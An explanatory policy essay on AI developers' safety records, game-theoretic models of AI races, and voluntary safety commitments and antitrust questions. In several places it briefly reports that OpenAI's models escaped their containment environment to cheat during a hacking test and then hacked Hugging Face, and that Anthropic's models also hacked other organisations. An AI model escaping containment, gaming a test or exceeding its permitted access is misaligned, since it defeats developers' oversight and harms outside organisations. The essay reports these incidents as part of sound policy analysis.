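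Anthropic has the best grades, but its head of safeguards research, Mrinank Sharma, resigned in February. He wrote in a farewell note, quoted by Mint, that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development.

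OpenAI and Anthropic had the two best grades, yet both disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked other organisations. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, after breaking out of the environment meant to contain them in order to cheat. OpenAI did not intend this. It was running the test to find out how dangerous its models were, as a careful developer should, but it did not contain them well enough.

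The two companies with the best grades have very capable models, test them more than most, and told the public what went wrong, so their disclosures don't show that they are the most dangerous. A company that never looked for such incidents would have none to report. xAI's evaluations had what one expert called "gaping holes", so it is not reassuring that xAI has made no similar disclosure.

Moonshot, the Chinese start-up whose open-weight models come closest to the leaders, removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training and accepted a less capable model as a result. This was unexpected given its reputation. Removing the material makes particular sense for an open-weight developer, because users can often strip out a model's refusals of dangerous requests, but to add missing knowledge they must find the material and train the model on it. The removal also makes the model less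 useful to defenders. Moonshot was not among the nine companies in the index. A regulator who assumed that every open-weight developer was careless would have misjudged Moonshot.

### Motive, competence or competitive position

Motive best explains why some rich companies do so little safety work. xAI raised $20 billion in January, so it could have afforded a serious safety team, but the July experts found no evidence that it had one. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff at Anthropic. Paying that many people $2 million each would have cost xAI $238 million a year, a little over 1% of the money it had just raised. xAI might have struggled to recruit that many, but it could have recruited some.

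A weak competitive position could instead explain why some companies do less on safety, since a company that is behind may feel it cannot spare the effort. Consistent with this, the three companies with the best safety grades are also among the strongest in capability. But Meta was also behind, and its safety score rose while xAI's fell. DeepSeek and Z.ai compete in the same market under the same government, yet their scores ended up far apart. Competitive position probably explains more about what the companies have in common than about how they differ. Four of them, with quite different attitudes to risk, retreated from their promises to pause, and some made restraint depend on what their rivals do.

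Lack of competence explains the break-ins better than bad motives do. OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger safety programmes than most of their competitors and still failed to contain their own models. Nobody has yet invented a method for controlling superintelligence, so even well-intentioned developers lack one. This is one reason why the highest grades in that area are still so low.

So part of the industry does care little about safety, but developers differ more in effort than in ideology. Rules aimed only at people who reject the idea of AI risk would miss most of the problem. They would not cover the careful companies whose models escaped, and they might not cover xAI. Musk has warned about AI for years and agreed in September that the industry should slow down, so persuading him that AI is dangerous would probably change very little.

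## Whether competition makes careful developers cut corners

A developer can care about safety and still neglect it if being careful would let a rival overtake it. Anthropic partly blamed competition when it dropped its pledge to stop training, and OpenAI complains that it lost ground by pausing in September. If rivalry does this to careful companies, there is a case for binding rules even if no developer is careless, and replacing every reckless manager would leave much of the danger in place. Most work on the question uses formal models, which are more useful for predicting when the pressure should be strong than for measuring it.

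### Two teams that both fear disaster

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

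A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. All the teams have the same values, and none is indifferent to disaster. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The model's solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. In the simplest case nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains εse/µ. But its AI also becomes more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. The two balance when

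s = µ/(en)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With two fully hostile teams and µ = 1, each chooses s = 0.5, and disaster is as likely as not.

When each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take more risk. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Suppose that two fully hostile teams (e = 1) have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.6. Its rival could match that score only by dropping every precaution, which would make disaster certain if it won, so it has no reason to try. If the leader were any safer, its rival could win with some precautions left. The chance of disaster is therefore 70%, although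 both teams want to avoid one. Doubling the lead would cut it to 40%.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | Importance of skill µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

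In this model, less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and adding teams nearly always raises it. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams but 4.0% with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to cut corners on safety. Ignorance of capabilities never makes the risk higher than knowledge of them does. That result surprised Armstrong and colleagues, and it is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open about their progress.

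### How cutting corners spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well instead of working out the best strategy in advance. Developers race in pairs over W rounds for a prize B. A safe developer pays a small cost and completes one step per round. An unsafe developer skips the cost and completes s steps per round, where s is now a speed greater than 1. However, with probability p, the unsafe developer suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

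Suppose the prize is 10,000, the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed, unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, and p is 60%, so unsafe developers keep the prize only 40% of the time. Ignoring the small sums earned along the way, two safe developers share the prize and average 50 per round each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and would average 75 each, but the risk of losing the prize reduces that to an expected 30. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize and expects 60, while the safe one gets nothing. Everyone would be better off if all were safe, but an unsafe developer beats its safe rival, others copy it, and they all end up with 30.

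In general, developers do better if all are safe when p > 1 − 1/s, but safety spreads by itself only when p > 1 − 1/(3s). The 3 appears because an unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half a prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. At a speed of s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%.

| Chance that unsafe work ends in disaster | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
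|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Slows useful work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Makes developers better off |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Changes little |

In other repeated games, players can often sustain cooperation by starting cooperatively and then copying their rival's last move. Starting out safe and then copying does not help here because an unsafe rival is already ahead after one round. With more than two developers, the middle range grows, and safety no longer spreads by itself even when the risk is high. If the prize is so distant that developers care more about steady earnings, safe conduct spreads at much lower levels of risk, and Han and colleagues find cases where more risk-taking would be better.

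The claim that rules do harm when the risk is below 33% rests on a calculation that includes only developers' gains and losses. At a 10% risk, a rule requiring safety would lower an unsafe developer's expected payoff from 67.5 to 50 per round. But if each disaster harmed outsiders more than about 2.3 times as much as it harmed the developer, the rule would do more good than harm. A pathogen or an attack on a power grid could easily do that much damage. The low-risk result is a good argument against strict rules on ordinary products, whose failures mostly hurt the seller.

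### Penalties and rewards

A second paper by Han, Pereira and colleagues, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), models what happens when safe developers can punish unsafe ones. A punisher slows an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, but loses some speed itself. If the penalty is severe enough to stop the rival, safe conduct prevails throughout the middle range of risk, even when punishing also stops the punisher. But effective penalties also suppress fast work in the low-risk range, where developers as a group would have gained from it.

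Rewards avoid that drawback. A safe developer can share staff or knowledge with another safe one, which speeds up the recipient but slows the giver. If the recipient gains half a step more per round than the giver loses, rewarders can compete with unsafe developers once the risk exceeds 67%, instead of 78%. But safe developers who accept help and give none do better than those who give it, so rewarders stay rare. Han and colleagues recommend rewards while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties once the danger is clearly high.

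The developers in this model reward and punish each other, so the results apply only loosely to governments. A government could fund rewards from taxes, which would solve the problem of developers who take help without giving it. Its penalties depend on officials doing their jobs, and *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which uses a related model, finds that regulators need incentives of their own to do so reliably. Badly aimed rules can also backfire. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak standard that applies only to firms adapting a general-purpose model can make the final product less safe than having no standard.

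### When companies can hold back by themselves

Askell and colleagues ask what would make it rational for a company to be careful without being forced. Suppose two companies earn 10 each if both are careful and 4 each if both are careless. If only one is careful, it earns 2 and its careless rival earns 12. Each company then earns more by being careless, whatever the other does. But if lost customers or a lawsuit cut the 12 to 8, a company would earn more on average by being careful if it was more than 50% sure its rival would be careful too. If the only careful company also earned 3 instead of 2, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

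Besides these two changes, Askell and colleagues identify three others: greater trust, larger gains when everyone is careful, and larger losses when nobody is. Repeated dealings help because a company that cheats can expect retaliation later, but a close contest makes cheating more tempting. OpenAI once promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. In the 2013 model, such a promise would lower the enmity e if rivals believed it.

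Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. Askell and colleagues note that Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, is generally considered less successful than the nuclear industry's system of mutual inspection. They suggest that the nuclear scheme works better because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real sanctions.

Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, treats the race as a game that never ends. A developer that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of cooperation later, so it cooperates if it cares enough about the future. In the paper's original example, a developer earns 12 by cheating, 10 by cooperating and 4 while being punished for cheating. Cooperation then lasts if the developer values next year's income at least a quarter as much as this year's, since (12 − 10)/(12 − 4) = 1/4. Young proposes a consortium whose members register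 training plans in advance, share their models' weights and lose access within 72 hours of a verified breach. The gains from sharing would grow as more developers joined. However, the proof relies on a theorem for games in which everybody can see who cheated, while the audits in Young's model miss a fifth of cheats. Young also admits that a developer could train a small model unnoticed and then scale it up quickly.

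Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study whether two firms interested only in profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed pace, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, and which one does depends largely on what each firm expects of the other.

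The risk of disaster needed to stop two firms from racing may be much higher than the public would accept. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 20% a year at full speed, and by 10% a year if both kept to the pace of safety research. They would be better off holding back only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 10% a year. At 5% a year they would race, because they would lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to others would hold back more readily.

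They also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their newest models, which seems to contradict the 2013 result about information. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level only once. They cannot bargain, so learning that a rival is close mainly tempts them to gamble. In the 2026 model, firms that can watch each other for years can respond to a rival speeding up by doing the same, and that threat deters cheating. AI companies release models every few months and react to each other constantly, so the 2026 model is a better guide to openness between them. The 2013 model might still fit a final sprint.

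*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result. In its model, a catastrophe would hit both competitors whichever of them caused it, so the risk doesn't affect the decision to go first and does nothing to slow the race. The disagreement is over whether one developer's restraint makes the world safer, which depends on whether the rival would slow down in response or build the same system anyway.

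### Races between a handful of laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, it takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with both figures taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but a laboratory that slows down alone is less likely to win the commercial prize.

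| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two laboratories race | 28 months | 53% |
| Four laboratories race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, but a head start matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule adds at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule maximises the laboratories' joint profit | 69 months | 6% |

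The laboratories would profit from the last arrangement, but none of them would choose it alone. Under a common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative risk by 0.25%. A laboratory in the race waits only if the month lowers that risk by 8.3%, because it bears a third of the danger it adds and loses ground to its rivals by waiting. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the White House accord, which sets no speed limit, to slow the race. Raising the required share of computing power for safety work from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe to 54%, but the laboratories use some of the extra safety to race faster.

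The size of these effects depends heavily on assumptions. Gan chose the value of a head start so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on research, which builds in a strong contest. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But if each laboratory first had to count all the danger its own research adds, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap. The model shows how a race could turn a modest preference for speed into a large risk, but its figures of 75% and 6% are not forecasts.

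*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger. In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each extra firm shifts the industry towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it. It would also mean that a call for regulation need not be an attempt to hold back smaller rivals.

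In their model, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too, whereas in Gan's model rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. They also find that limits on computing power make a crowded race safer but can make a race between a few firms more dangerous, because a firm with more resources can do more safety work. A government that wanted to use such limits would therefore need to know how many serious competitors there were.

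### Three assumptions and a careless rival

These models mostly assume a large prize for coming first. In the table above, halving how much a head start matters lowers the risk from 75% to 49%. So far the AI market has not been winner-takes-all. Anthropic started years after OpenAI and still overtook it among one payment company's business customers. Askell and colleagues add that the race may never end, and companies would then have to keep competing to stay ahead. But if companies' leaders believe that the first AI able to improve itself will decide the outcome, they will race as if it were true.

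The models also assume that safety slows developers down. Some safety measures, such as training on human feedback, improve the product, and developers would keep them even in a desperate race. The models apply to other measures, such as waiting for a slow test to finish or leaving a dangerous ability out of a product.

A third assumption is that developers know how dangerous their shortcuts are. Suppose that an AI built without precautions would certainly cause a disaster, but the two hostile teams in the first row of the 2013 table think the chance is only 50%. They would choose a safety level of 0.5 if they knew the true risk, but the same calculation with their mistaken belief leads both to drop every precaution. The model of imitation has a different problem, because developers can learn from other people's disasters only if they survive those disasters themselves.

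In most of the models, every developer has the same values, which helps show that good intentions are not enough. A careless rival makes disaster more likely. If a leader with a lead of 0.3 faces a rival who shares its fear of disaster, and their enmity is 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.6. If the rival does not care about disaster and takes no precautions, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. The careful team still wins, but the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. So a rule that made only the careless developer take precautions would also make the careful one safer.

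### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a version of the imitation game online for money. Playing in pairs, they chose between safe work, which moved them one step, and unsafe work, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The more often a player chose unsafe work, the more likely they were to lose everything if they won, up to a 10%, 60% or 90% chance.

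The two hypotheses the researchers registered in advance failed. Players were no safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In further analysis of 338 players, people tended to copy their opponents. For a player who had just played safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing unsafe work were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, was weaker, barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

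Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. Players also bore the risk of their own choices, whereas the harms at issue in AI would fall mostly on others. The experiment is decent evidence that people become less careful when their rivals are careless, but it reveals hardly anything about how companies with boards, lawyers and safety teams behave.

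### Shortened testing at OpenAI

The most direct evidence about companies is an April 2025 Financial Times report, citing eight people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's testers now had days where they once had months (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* notes that GPT-4 had received six months of testing. The sources said OpenAI cut testing time to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

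Similar complaints followed in 2026. МК's *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned of inadequate checks months before new models came out, and that managers sped up tests to meet release dates. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

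Rivalry can also determine what a company works on. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes how unconfirmed online rumours that Anthropic had already solved a famous mathematical problem prompted OpenAI to set an internal model to work on it.

These accounts fit the models, but they come mostly from unhappy insiders at one company. Shorter testing is not necessarily worse, since automated tests can do in a day what once took people weeks, although the Financial Times' sources did describe the tests as less thorough. A company can also set a release date because of investors or a planned conference, with no rival involved. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, so better containment would probably have done more to prevent it than longer testing.

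OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that competition does not always make developers cut corners. The company held the model back a day before its annual developers' conference, an awkward time to have less to show. But RedState's *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month, so it still had a new model to sell. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra would have been harder if OpenAI had only had an ageing model to sell.

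Competition therefore probably erodes safety at careful companies, though nobody has measured by how much. The pressure should be worst when a few companies are nearly level and expect to gain a great deal from being first, which is roughly the position of OpenAI and Anthropic. That supports rules that bind close rivals at the same time, but none of these models can show that a real government would write good rules or enforce them. A better test of the pressure would compare how long a company tests its AI systems when a rival has just released one and when no rival has. The companies have the dates needed for this comparison and could publish them.

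## What voluntary promises have achieved

Rival developers could ease the pressure to cut corners by jointly and publicly promising to be careful. Governments have collected several such promises from AI companies since 2023, and opponents of new laws often offer them as the alternative. Whether promises can replace law depends mostly on the developers that care least about safety.

### The White House commitments of 2023

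In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden White House. They agreed, among other things, to attack their own models to look for dangers, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights from theft and reward outsiders who reported flaws. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation covered the same issues.

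Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. Companies scored about 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta got 67%, no other company got more than 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

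Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also advertises them. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-made images and sound, but half the companies made no models that generate these and mostly passed by default. The companies that did averaged 84%.

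A zero means the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, which does not prove that the company broke it. A company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights, for example. Other scores may be too generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its services makes some abuse impossible to detect. Some promises were too vague to break. The companies said, for instance, that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and the White House set up no way to monitor whether they did.

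It is also unclear how much the promises changed companies' behavior. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, scored an average of 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first signatories' existing business better. If so, those companies' high scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign.

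### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 of them promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks. Four more joined later. According to the law firm Freshfields, the frameworks had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and the companies had to release details before a summit in France in early 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. The signatories included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

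By late 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that more than half of the published frameworks dated from that year, so the deadline probably prompted some companies to act. But when the deadline arrived, most of the original 16 signatories had not kept every part of the promise, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group (Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025)). *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, named Mistral, all three Chinese signatories and two others as having no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

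*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34% and OpenAI 33%, and the median was 18%. The standard was deliberately high, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised much more without inventing anything. SaferAI, the non-profit where the researchers work, had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%, so that score deserves some suspicion.

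Cohere, whose chief executive later called the proposed slowdown a cartel, came last with 8%. Its framework leaves out the danger of AI acting autonomously or copying itself because the company considers the research on it immature. This may be an honest disagreement about the evidence, but it shows that a company writing its own framework can leave out a danger it doubts.

Many frameworks also left the hardest decisions open. Companies wrote that they "may consider" steps such as pausing development, and often did not say who could order a pause. Several companies measured the danger of their models relative to what competitors had already released. This means one careless release makes it easier for every other company to justify a dangerous model, so the promise weakens when companies start cutting safety to compete.

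Among the companies that published a framework, xAI is the most telling case. Its draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking skills exceeded those thresholds. It did not publish the usual report on the model's tests, although it had promised to share such results. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The draft was not binding, and xAI might have had technical reasons for the change. But outsiders could notice the change only because xAI had published the draft, which it might never have done without the Seoul promise.

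The table compares the promises of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, ordered by their safety grades.

| Company | Score on the 2023 promises | Seoul promise to publish a framework (late 2025) | Score for the framework | White House accord of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Published | 34% | Signed |
| OpenAI | 83% | Published | 33% | Signed |
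| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | Published | 20% | Signed (Google) |
| Meta | 67% | Published | 21% | Signed |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Did not sign | Signed, did not publish | None | Did not sign |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | Did not sign | None | Did not sign |
| xAI | Did not sign | Published | 16% | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | Did not sign | None | Did not sign |
| Mistral | Did not sign | Signed, did not publish | None | Did not sign |

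The three companies with the best safety grades made every promise and published a framework. Of the other six, only Meta and xAI published one. Promises have thus achieved least among the companies that supporters of binding rules think most need them. The comparison is slightly circular, because publishing a framework counts for a small part of the institute's grade.

### The call to slow down

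Amodei began a third round on 12 September 2026 with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing too fast for researchers to build it safely, and cited early signs of AI improving itself and the Hugging Face break-in. As Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, summarises the plan, it had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models.
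2. All the AI laboratories in democratic countries would commit to a common set of safety rules.
3. The United States and China would coordinate the development of AI models.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed the same day that frontier AI development needed pacing and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to The Indian Express, Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Hassabis also pointed to his company's proposal for an industry body that would design tests and work with federal agencies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors on 13 September and announced a code of conduct for his company's models.

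Sacks replied that the companies were already free to slow down. He wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was for them to agree not to build it, and that demanding their favourite regulations in exchange would look like blackmail. Trump told reporters in Ireland on 13 September that America was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers he said would not happen, as Huang and Isaac reported. He also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

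Sacks has a point. A company that believes its next model could kill everyone does not need permission to stop training it. But Amodei wanted his rivals to slow down too, and if Sacks meant that the companies should agree on this among themselves, such an agreement might be illegal.

### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Antitrust law bars competitors from making some agreements that restrict competition, such as deals to fix prices or limit output. Amodei therefore asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

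Whether companies risk breaking antitrust law depends largely on what they discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Companies could probably warn each other about a new jailbreak on similar terms. Talks about release dates, spending on training or the pace of development are riskier because they resemble a deal to limit output. So Altman was probably right about evaluators and common safety tests, and Amodei had reason to worry about a joint slowdown.

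Officials did not want to grant an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulations and an exemption at the same time, since they might use both to keep out challengers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a specific concern. His department was considering guidance, which could clarify when the government would not act against companies but could not stop private citizens from suing them. Woodward's predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, argued that the law already allows genuine cooperation on safety.

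Four people who subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued on 18 September. They argued that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google had illegally agreed to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the alleged agreement consisted largely of Amodei's essay and the approving replies that his rivals posted the same day. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies controlled safety.

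Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, rather than a narrow waiver, that would cover a coordinated slowdown. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors in mid-November whether such a slowdown needed special protection.

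The legal risk of joint promises weakens the case for relying on voluntary commitments. A company can promise to hire an auditor fairly safely, but that slows nobody down. A joint promise to wait would relieve the competitive pressure, but the companies might be taken to court for it. A law that set the pace of development would avoid much of this difficulty, because each company could obey it without making a deal with its rivals.

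### The White House accord

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in hacking, biology and chemistry, and that stop models from breaking into other systems
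- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from both sets of checkers

The accord has no legal force. Its text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump, however, called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Nadella attended the White House meeting without signing, as did Jeff Bezos of Amazon and the leaders of the chip company AMD and the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

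The accord is weaker than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because none of its four layers includes a threshold above which a company must not develop or release a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single method of testing. After studying the 2023 promises, Wang and colleagues had advised governments to make future ones precise, aim them at the right companies and let the public verify them. The accord is fairly well targeted, since most of its signatories train frontier models. But it leaves the companies to work out the standards, and the four layers do not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings.

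Karpf doubts that evaluators inside a company would stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government makes them. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers beside them did, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earned the same, they would depend on money from people with a stake in the company's success. METR already has financial and personal ties to Anthropic that competitors would not accept, according to Olson. An evaluator with employee-like access should still find problems that nobody could see from published documents, even if it is too friendly with the company.

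The signatories have so far mostly agreed on dates. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials on 4 October and gave it 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 3 December the group met all six companies, which agreed to these deadlines, as listed by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

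| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish their work. Still, a deadline makes a broken promise easier to spot, and the 2023 commitments had none. Ferguson, the FTC chairman who distrusted the companies' request for an exemption, attended the December meeting as one of the group's vice chairs. xAI will be the most informative company to watch because it has the worst safety grade of the signatories and a history of publishing less than it promised.

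### Where promises work and where they fail

Governments can obtain promises much faster than they can pass laws, as the accord shows, but companies take longer to keep promises than to make them. Companies had about nine months to publish the frameworks they promised in Seoul, and many missed the deadline.

Companies can also adapt promises quickly to new dangers. The accord mentions models that break into other systems, and it came only weeks after several companies disclosed such incidents. The same flexibility also lets companies loosen their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, and without records of what changed and why, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from backsliding.

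Perhaps the greatest success of voluntary promises is that they gave legislators something to copy. Anthropic, OpenAI and others were writing safety frameworks before any law required it, and California's law and the European Union's code of practice now require such frameworks from the developers they cover. Supporters of promises can fairly say that laws written in 2023, before anyone had tried these frameworks, would probably have been worse, which is a reason to start with promises but not to rely on them alone.

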